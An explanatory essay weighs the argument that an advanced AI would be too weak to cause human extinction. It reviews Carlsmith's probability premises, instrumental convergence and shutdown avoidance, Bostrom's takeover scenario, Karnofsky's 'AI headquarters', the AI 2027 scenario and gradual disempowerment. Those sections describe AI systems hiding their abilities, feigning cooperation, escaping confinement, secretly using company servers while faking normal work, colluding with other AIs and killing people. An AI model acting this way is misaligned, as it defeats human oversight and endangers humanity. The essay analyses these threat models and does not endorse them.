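# Could an advanced AI cause human extinction, or would it be too weak to act?

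## What is claimed, and where the objection applies

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. The best-known expression of this concern is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published on May 30, 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, at the time the two most-cited computer scientists. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear disarmament. Some critics suspected a public relations exercise or an attempt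 by the companies to shape their own regulation. The signatures are evidence that many well-informed people take the possibility seriously, but the statement does not explain how AI could cause extinction.

One kind of objection, the objection from weakness, is that an AI system could not cause human extinction if it tried, even if it were very intelligent and hostile. On this view, the system has no body, it needs people to test its ideas and keep its hardware running, and people would stop it. How strong the objection is depends partly on which disaster is in question.

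### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes that public debate tends to treat as one. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that people survive but are permanently unable to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. Losing today's states and technologies would not be enough, because a viable civilization need not resemble the present one. Permanent human disempowerment means that people may be numerous and even prosperous, but have lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic way of regaining it. Existential risk covers all three.

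These definitions are strict. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. To show that recovery is impossible, someone would have to explain what keeps the survivors from ever rebuilding; a long period without recovery is not enough.

For the same reason, evidence that AI could do severe harm is not yet evidence that it could cause extinction. People live all over the world, they depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some of them would adapt after the institutions around them had gone. An argument that AI could bring down the financial system or start a regional war therefore needs a further mechanism that reaches the survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the pathway that an argument for extinction has to support. A hazardous process begins, has real-world effects, spreads widely, escapes attempts to stop it and grows into a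 catastrophe for civilization as a whole, and then the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Some of these steps can coincide, and some pathways skip a few, but each step in a given pathway needs its own evidence.

There are several barriers along the pathway. Developers try to give a system the right goals, evaluate it before release, and limit its permissions. Regulators can forbid its use, operators can interrupt it, and a prepared society can recover. A single barrier is enough to block the pathway if it works against the mechanism in question. But several barriers may rely on the same infrastructure or the same mistaken assumption and fail together, so they can't be treated as independent.

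A little notation makes the point about evidence plain. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let E be any of the three permanent outcomes. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E without C).

Evidence of severe harm bears mostly on P(C). Someone who raises the objection from weakness can concede that P(C) is high and still hold that P(E | C) is tiny. If P(C) were 20%, for instance, and one such catastrophe in a hundred ended in a permanent loss, the first term would be 0.2%. The last term covers cases without a catastrophe, such as a gradual disempowerment in which people hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take any back. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers on any of these quantities.

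The objection is stronger against extinction than against disempowerment. To cause extinction, an AI would have to reach even the last person in the most remote refuge, while disempowerment could leave that person unharmed. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have divided the task of causing extinction into four requirements.

### Capability and power

Capability is different from power, though people often use the words interchangeably. Capability is what a system can do on a task when it has the access and tools the task needs. Power is the actual ability to change the world, and it depends on access, resources and other people as well as on capability. The same model has more power when it can send messages, spend money and run code than when it is isolated in a test environment. For example, a system with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records, however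 well it understands them.

Sienicki and Sienicki break down the power of an AI acting on its own into capability, autonomy (how far it can choose and carry out steps without approval), access, persistence over time and strategic competence (skill at anticipating and adapting to the responses of others). High capability implies little about the other four. A fairly limited system may also have great influence if many institutions rely on it.

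In these terms, the objection from weakness is that an AI's power would stay low however high its capability rose. The obvious reply is that access can grow. The system with read-only access may still persuade someone who can edit the records, and operators tend to widen the permissions of a system that proves useful. Much of the dispute is over how much access a very capable system could gain, starting from little.

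### Why a system might seek power at all

The usual reason for expecting an AI to want power is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system that is trying to cure a disease, run a company or prove theorems will get more done with more computers and money, and nothing done once it is switched off. If it can plan and understands its own situation, it has a reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown, even without malice or any attachment to its own existence. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also includes self-improvement, better technology and protecting the system's goals from change among these intermediate goals. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide and seek in a simulated world. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding, yet they learned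 to seize movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because whoever controlled them tended to win. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. Any assignment of rewards to states can be shuffled so that the rewards fall on different states. Turner and colleagues proved that in at least half of the shuffled versions, the best course favors states that keep more options open. Shutdown keeps none open, so an ideal agent avoids it for most reward functions, in this sense of "most".

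Philosophers dispute how much this reasoning shows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power might help with many goals without agents pursuing it, and that agents might pursue it without going as far as permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that they would go that far. Most people would find more money useful and still would not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad also proposes replacing the theorem's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which an agent might, say, count sheep. The theorem would then imply that most agents enter Dreamland and stay there. So either the danger is easy to remedy, or counting states predicts behavior poorly.

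That is a strong objection to the theorem as a proof of danger, but it does not settle what trained systems will want, which Carlsmith also regards as an empirical question. The objection that an AI would be too weak to act does not depend on the answer. From here on, we assume that the AI wants power over people, or wants them dead, and the dispute is over whether it could succeed.

### Carlsmith's six premises

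Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, is useful because it assigns a probability to each step of the case for risk. It covers the period up to 2070 and concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power would do for them. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The short labels are Thorstad's.

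| Premise | What it claims | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
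| Disempowerment | This power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%, but he did not publish new values for the separate premises with it. Neither figure deserves much weight as a measurement. When he put low and high estimates into the original calculation, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying many premises can also bias the result, for example if people estimating the later premises find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. Both figures estimate the probability of human disempowerment, not extinction. An AI could disempower humans by killing everyone,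 but Carlsmith allows that it might instead come to power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

The objection from weakness applies to the disempowerment premise. Carlsmith gives that premise a probability of only 40% because he accepts part of the objection. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far less than control of the world would require. The success of an attempt to take power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's capability, and the defenders would probably have advanced AI of their own. Research can stall while waiting for experiments, and factories and laboratories are hard to hide. He also warns against assuming that a system better than humans could do anything physically possible.

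If the other five premises keep their original values, the total is 12.8% of the probability assigned to disempowerment. The table shows the total for three values of that probability, first with the original premise values and then assuming the first four premises have already come true.

| Probability of the disempowerment premise | Total by 2070, other premises at Carlsmith's values | Total if the first four premises are true |
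|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 38% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 76% |

Two readers who agree about everything else can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of twenty if one finds the objection persuasive and the other thinks it fails. The right-hand column is closer to the question here because it assumes that capable, misaligned systems (systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended) are already seeking power. Experts and forecasters disagree widely over these premises, and the arithmetic does not show who is right.

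The disempowerment premise applies only to worlds in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so an objector who gives it 4% has to explain why systems capable of that much would so rarely go on to disempower humanity. Anyone who thinks that an AI without a body could hardly do anything should also give the power-seeking premise a lower probability. With that premise at 10% and disempowerment at 4%, the total falls to about 0.08%. This position is more consistent, but it is also a stronger claim, because it treats large disasters as unlikely too.

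### Today's systems, or any system

People who say AI is too weak to cause human extinction may mean that today's systems could not do it, or that no system ever could. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to defend one with facts that support only the other.

If the objection is about today's systems, it has to hold for those of December 2026, which are far ahead of the chatbots of a few years ago. The strongest work as agents, alone or in large teams. They take a goal, plan, use software tools, check the results and carry on. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, and it has proved mathematical results that people had tried and failed to prove for generations. The objection can no longer rest on the idea that AI reasons badly or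 loses track of a task after a few steps.

But none of these feats amounts to control of a power station, a laboratory or an army. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, find no demonstration that current or moderately capable systems could bring about any of the three permanent outcomes. Today's systems are probably too weak to cause extinction. This claim is compatible with Carlsmith's argument, which concerns systems that people may build over several decades, and it has to be checked again with every new generation of models.

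The claim that no AI system could cause human extinction would, if true, permanently answer the argument that one might. To support it, an objector has to find a barrier that remains however capable AI becomes. Possible barriers include experiments that take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is, and the upkeep that people now provide for chips and power plants. But such barriers may depend on current conditions. If robots took over the upkeep, an AI could stop needing human workers without becoming any more intelligent.

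## The view that greater intelligence would be enough

Some researchers think that no barrier would hold against a sufficiently capable AI, because a far more intelligent system might find ways around barriers that stop people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) worked this idea out in detail in *Superintelligence*, his book about AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have since defended a much more confident version.

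### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom thinks we could learn very little from test scores about whether a superintelligent program could take control of the world if it wanted to. Even if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do in practice, and a chess rating predicts only chess results. He therefore lists six tasks that matter in a struggle for power, and he says that a system has a "superpower" if it reaches a high enough level at one of them.

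| Superpower | Skills | What the system could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and research | Greater intelligence, and through it the other skills |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, even against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
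| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing new technologies | Military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Profitable intellectual work | Funds for hardware, services and influence |

An AI without a body might still be able to act in the physical world. If it can hack, it might take over robots and automated laboratories. If it can persuade people, it might recruit them to act for it, and if it can earn money, it might hire them.

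Bostrom defines a superpower relative to the abilities of others, however. A system has the hacking or strategizing superpower only if it is far better than its opponents. For technology research, economic productivity and intelligence amplification, it has to far exceed the rest of civilization combined. At most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Almost by definition, then, a system with all six superpowers could overpower humanity. The substantive claim is that some system would get that far ahead of everyone else, including everyone else's AI. Bostrom thinks this is likely if AI advances quickly from human level to far beyond it, because the leading project could then gain a decisive advantage before its rivals caught up.

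His takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can improve its own intelligence, initially with a lot of human help. Second, it becomes better at AI design than they are, and each improvement speeds up the next. Third, it prepares in secret. It hides its abilities, pretends to be cooperative, escapes any confinement and gathers money, computing power and human helpers. Fourth, when it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. It might strike suddenly with a weapon it has secretly developed and deployed. If it were sure that nobody could stop it, it might wipe people out without targeting them, by covering the planet with power plants and computing centers until they had nowhere left to live.

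Bostrom warns against fixating on the details, which he regards as unknowable. He also assumes that the AI would not choose a plan so stupid that people today can foresee its failure. That is a fair assumption about a clever opponent, but it means that a flaw in any particular plan never counts against the scenario. The assumption also does not establish that a plan without such a flaw exists.

### Yudkowsky and Soares: an easy call

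In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky makes three points. First, human ability sets no upper limit on what an AI could do. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, overtook all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Second, a system with enough "cognitive power" and a reasonable channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection, could without difficulty gain overwhelming power that no longer depended on human infrastructure. Yudkowsky's usual example is self-replicating nanomachines, microscopic machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built these, and the claim is that physics permits them. Third, people would have to get such a system's goals right on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

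The second point is the main reply to the objection that an AI would be too weak to act, and its strength depends largely on how much intelligence would be enough. Few would deny that some conceivable level of intelligence would be enough, but people disagree about how high that level is and whether anyone will build a system that reaches it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." They say that they do not mean this as hyperbole. Their concern is a machine smarter than humanity collectively, not the AI that existed when they were writing in early 2025.

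Yudkowsky and Soares explain their confidence by distinguishing easy calls from hard calls. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt. They regard the date and method of extinction as hard calls and the outcome as an easy one. The middle part of their book tells a story in which an AI ends the world, but they offer only the ending as a prediction.

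We can be sure the ice cube will melt because physics explains why almost every path leads to a puddle. To be as sure that superintelligence would defeat humanity, we would need to show that almost every path leads to that outcome. Two arguments are meant to show this.

### The argument from human dominance

Bostrom and Yudkowsky and Soares all appeal to the position of humans among the animals. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

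1. Humans dominate the other animals. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas.
2. They do so because of a modest advantage in intelligence.
3. A much larger advantage in intelligence would bring at least comparable power over those without it.
4. A superintelligence would have such an advantage over humans.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence could dominate humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this view with a parable in which gods compete through the species they have made. The god of the early humans expects to win because of their brains. The redwood-god objects that intelligence can't get a creature into orbit, since its body would first have to produce rocket fuel. Humans did reach orbit, by building what their bodies lacked. The objection that an AI would be too weak to act because it has no hands may be the same mistake.

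Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the view that greater intelligence would be enough. She compares a Stone Age genius with a present-day American of average ability. Fetching a pot of water could take the genius a whole day, while the American can order drinks from other continents. Grace argues that the American's power comes from knowledge that people have shared and stored over many generations, and from institutions that let millions of them coordinate, and that individual intelligence adds little to it. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians, working on it. On this view, we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than any person to outdo a whole society.

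Bostrom can partly answer this objection, because his argument already includes culture. He holds that intelligence made humans powerful by letting them pass on culture more efficiently, and that a superintelligence could accumulate knowledge much faster. In *Superintelligence 8* (2014), notes for an online reading group on his book, Grace asked why general intelligence should explain human success when improvements specific to storing and communicating information might explain it as well. But computers are good at both, and Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. If she is right, her correction may make little difference to the outcome.

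If power comes from taking part in a society, an AI's power depends on what people let it own, earn and decide, and the proceeds of its work may go to its owners. This affects how quickly AI could gain control more than whether it could. It is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could seize control overnight, but a much weaker reason to feel safe from AI systems that together do as much thinking as a society.

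Other animals are a problem for the third premise. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes in her notes, observes that the large growth in brains before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. He asks whether a superintelligence might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, rather than as a human does to a mouse. Grace adds that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Among people, too, the advantage of intelligence looks modest. By the estimates she cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

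But humans, unlike elephants and gnats, build up technology over generations. Even with only stone tools, clothing and fire, people spread across the planet, while chimpanzees did not. Perhaps intelligence brings little power below some threshold and a great deal above it. That would explain why elephants have little power despite their intelligence, but we still wouldn't know whether there is another threshold above the human level. If there isn't, a superintelligence would do the kinds of things that human societies do, only faster and better, and its advantage would depend on how much room for improvement remains.

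### How much room there is above human level

The fourth premise concerns headroom, Grace's term for how much greater intelligence could improve on human performance at a task. Some tasks have almost none. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and a superintelligent designer could hardly make a fork twice as useful. Complexity limits headroom in other tasks. Weather is chaotic, so an AI probably could not forecast it much further ahead than people can. Grace expects more headroom in tasks limited by speed of thought, and in contests, where a player only has to be better than the opponent. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though she does not find this obvious.

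MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI could become far more intelligent than humans. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution could not keep enlarging the human brain, partly because a wider birth canal would have made walking harder. Engineers, however, can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.

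The hardware comparison is good evidence that thinking could be much faster. Success at Go is less convincing as a guide to politics or medicine, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn the exact result of each. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, argues that limits on training data make it easier to improve within the human range than beyond it. He also expects AI systems to be "spiky", superhuman at some skills and foolish at others. He would call an AI superintelligent if it could advance technology by a century in one year, given independent control of laboratories and factories. People who raise the objection from weakness doubt that an AI would ever get that control.

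An AI with uneven skills might still defeat us, however, because it would need to be better only at the tasks that decided the contest. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions in which Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, counts on its extra pieces to win a game that is in fact a draw. Despite this weakness, Stockfish easily beats every human player.

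People will have better tools too. Grace argues that an AI agent should be compared with humans who use the latest AI, not with humans on their own. If ordinary software can supply most of the agent's skills on request, its lead over those humans may be small, at least in large and slow tasks such as research. It would keep more of its lead in situations that change quickly.

### Does the argument prove too much?

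Grace also restates the argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what is best for humanity, and a large firm can do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning, corporations would take control of the future and leave humanity with almost nothing of value. Corporations do cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world.

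Unlike an advanced AI, corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from within, and they may be neither intelligent nor coherent enough to take over. Grace answers that the original argument should then include these features, because its conclusion depends on them.

In his discussion of conspiracies, Bostrom imagines that 60 people in a group of 100 could seize power and shut out the rest. But 35 of the 60 could then do the same to the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could turn on the remaining 15. Anyone who can see this coming has a reason to uphold the existing rules. An AI that was a single unified agent would not face this risk of betrayal.

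That is a real difference, and so is speed. But the revised argument holds only for an AI that can act without the continuing consent of many people. A corporation is intelligent in its way, but it still needs its employees. The objection that an AI would be too weak disputes whether it could do without people, or keep them working for it without their knowing it.

### The chess analogy

The other supporting argument concerns prediction:

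1. When one chess player is far stronger than the other, we can predict who will win without predicting the moves.
2. A struggle for control between a superintelligence and humanity would be like such a game.
3. Therefore, we can predict that the superintelligence would win without knowing how.

The first premise almost certainly holds for an ordinary game. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum offers to bet their life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters, working together and taking a day over each move. The analogy also answers the common demand that anyone who fears AI first explain exactly how it would win. Anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's winning moves would play as well as Stockfish, so our failure to think of a way for an AI to win is weak evidence that there is none.

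But an ordinary chess game starts with equal forces. An amateur with a rating of about 1,100, a modest club level at best, played Stockfish with some of the program's pieces removed at the start. Stockfish still won every game without a knight. The amateur won about 2% of games when it lacked a rook, about half when it lacked both bishops and 90% when it lacked its queen. Better players need less help. A grandmaster won 80% of games against Komodo, another strong program, when it started without a knight. Superior skill can overcome a disadvantage only up to a point, and an advanced AI would start at a disadvantage because humanity would control the factories, the armies and the power switches.

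The experiment may understate what intelligence can do. Stockfish's training did not cover such lopsided openings, and a more adaptable player might handle them better. An AI could also acquire money and allies during the contest, whereas chess pieces never change sides. Still, a prediction must account for the strength of each side's starting position, which the simple form of the analogy leaves out.

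In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh rejects the second premise. Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible, but thinks that forecasters of extinction treat the physical world like a chessboard or a computer to hack. In chess, both players see every piece and know every rule, so a program can work out the consequences of a move without making it. The physical world is only partly known, plans run into friction and material shortages, and some events cannot be predicted.

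According to a comment on the chess experiment published as *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an intelligence advantage may help only on average over a long time when uncertainty is great. Someone much smarter than a meteorologist would still struggle to make a better weather forecast for one day a year from now. A struggle for control of the world might likewise be a single event with a very uncertain outcome.

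Skill is still an advantage when information is hidden, as it is in poker. Hidden information can also favor the attacker, because people might not know that an AI was working against them, whereas a chess player knows that a game is under way and sees every move. An AI would not have to rely on one long-range forecast, since it could take small steps, watch the results and wait. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than people do to learn how the world works. These replies make it reasonable to expect the more intelligent side to have an advantage, but they do not make its victory as predictable as a win by Stockfish from the normal starting position, a forecast supported by thousands of earlier games.

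### Serious risk without near-certainty

Many people who take the danger seriously do not go nearly as far as Yudkowsky and Soares. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two safety researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Buck Shlegeris gives "maybe 20%" for a broader set of harms within a year, including death, enslavement and the side effects of AI-related wars or biological weapons. Either estimate would justify drastic precautions, but neither implies that extinction is easy to predict.

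Bostrom infers from human dominance only that a much more intelligent entity would plausibly be "potentially extremely powerful", and he warns that many points in his book are probably wrong. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

This middle position fits the two arguments better. To be nearly certain of defeat, we would have to know that there is a lot of room to improve on human ability in the skills that matter, that one system or a united group of them gets far ahead, and that intelligence can make up for a very poor starting position, but to accept a serious risk, we only have to admit that all of this might be true. Grace thinks the answer also depends on the total amount of thinking that AI systems do, which arguments about intelligence tend to leave out. AI systems that were together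 slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could.

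## The view that large numbers of human-level AIs would be enough

AI might not need superintelligence to defeat us if the total amount of thinking matters more than the brilliance of any one system. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He has in mind a great many human-level systems, each able to do roughly any work a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. None would have to be cleverer than a good scientist or software engineer.

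### How one system becomes hundreds of millions

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it does. Once training is over, the same chips can run copies. Researchers count computing work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, and he imagined that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. The calculation has four steps:

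1. Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 320 million years of running time.

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Because the copies could run day and night, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people each working 2,000 hours a year.

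Both inputs are uncertain. The computing power assumed for running each AI is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and with her figure the number of AIs would fall to about 32 million. The training run is ten times larger than the largest she expected to be possible in 2036. At 2021 prices it would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. The developer would also have to keep the chips after training or pay for as many again, though investors would probably provide the money once they saw that the system worked.

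A country of 300 million skilled people would be a great power, but it could not defeat all other countries combined. Karnofsky treats 300 million AI copies only as a starting point, and his argument depends more on the growth that follows. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use existing hardware more efficiently, and their number might soon reach billions.

### The same calculation with 2026 figures

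According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, the largest known training run produced xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is one two-thousandth of the run in the 2036 scenario. If each copy needed as much computing as in that scenario, 5 × 10^26 FLOP could run only about 160,000 copies for a year. But the computing used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a training run would reach the scenario's 10^30 FLOP around 2030.

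Karnofsky's assumed computing requirement of 10^14 FLOP per second looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token (a word or part of a word). At 10^14 FLOP per second, GPT-5 would produce between 170 and 1,000 tokens a second, while a person thinks at about eight. But on difficult work it uses many more tokens than a person would, typically 100,000 to 1 million for software tasks that take people an hour. Matching a person's pace on those tasks would take between about 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so Karnofsky's figure is toward the high end of the range.

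Epoch AI also estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could support in late 2025, counting only tasks that AI could already do. OpenAI's models produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, this equals the work of 80 million people. A second estimate, based on software tasks, gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

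Other methods give very different answers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, estimates that the world's computing power could support only 6.8 million digital workers, because it assumes that each produces 100 tokens a second. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after AI reached general human ability.

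| Basis of the estimate | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's scenario for 2036 | About 300 million |
| Grok 4's training run, at the same running cost | About 160,000 |
| OpenAI's hardware in 2025, Epoch AI's median | 7 million |
| OpenAI's hardware in 2025, at 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain | About 100,000 |
| All the world's AI hardware in early 2026, at 100 tokens a second | 6.8 million |

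According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, OpenAI's 7 million would have become about 32 million a year later. But these are not yet human-level workers. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. AI developers may therefore be able to run large numbers of AIs before those AIs are as capable as the argument assumes.

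### Acting without bodies

Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by imagining another planet with a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people who want to bring down our civilization but can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them even if none of them ever set foot on Earth, and that the same is true of a large population of AIs.

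However, the comparison leaves out the important fact that AIs run in buildings that people own. People on another planet would have their own food and power, and nobody here could switch them off. Karnofsky recognizes that if it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are.

His AIs therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, so that on paper it belonged to people. The AIs might instead take over part of a company's servers and fake the signs of normal work, or make a deal with a government. From there they could buy more computing power and build factories and weapons. Eventually the site might be able to deter an attack, as many small countries can today.

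Running only a few copies of a human-level AI might not remove the danger. If people restricted such AI to a small part of the world's hardware, an escaped system could still use the rest. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, compares this situation to having dry tinder everywhere that a spark could ignite. One AI could break into enough servers to copy itself, earn money and rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like an ordinary trading business.

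### AI 2027: people build the factories

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a way for AI to get factories and robots without seizing them. In the branch that ends in takeover, the fictional American company OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of its Agent-4 system by September 2027. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times faster. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

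Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Officials and generals come to rely on its advice. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones without the usual red tape, and investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come to build factories for high pay, following Agent-5's instructions through phones and glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

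In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor that is supposed to serve everyone, but the AIs have made a deal with each other. The successor keeps expanding its industry until people are in its way, and in 2030 it kills them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

These systems become superintelligent during the scenario, so it goes well beyond human-level AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics and strategy than a typical corporate lobbyist. This is believable early on, because the officials already want economic growth and a military lead, and Agent-5 mostly has to encourage them. It is less convincing for the factories, whose designs are generations ahead of human ones.

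The scenario's accompanying *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. Together, those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered many other branches and are not committed to this one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that only one side in the story gets the benefit of AI. The scenario does weaken the objection that an AI cannot act physically, since people act on its behalf for their own reasons. But it requires them to keep agreeing for about three years, at the committee vote, when the military deploys Agent-5 and each time the zones expand.

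### Gradual disempowerment: no attack at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen without a plot or an attack. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces.

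A state that lives on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content, a problem already seen in some oil-rich states. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but their automated replacements might not. An ideology that destroys the people who hold it tends to die out with them, but that limit would disappear if AI systems could keep the ideology going among themselves.

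This result could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defense falls behind its rivals. The obvious remedies can make things worse. For example, if the state supports people who no longer earn wages, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think the same result could come about even if every AI system did what its user asked.

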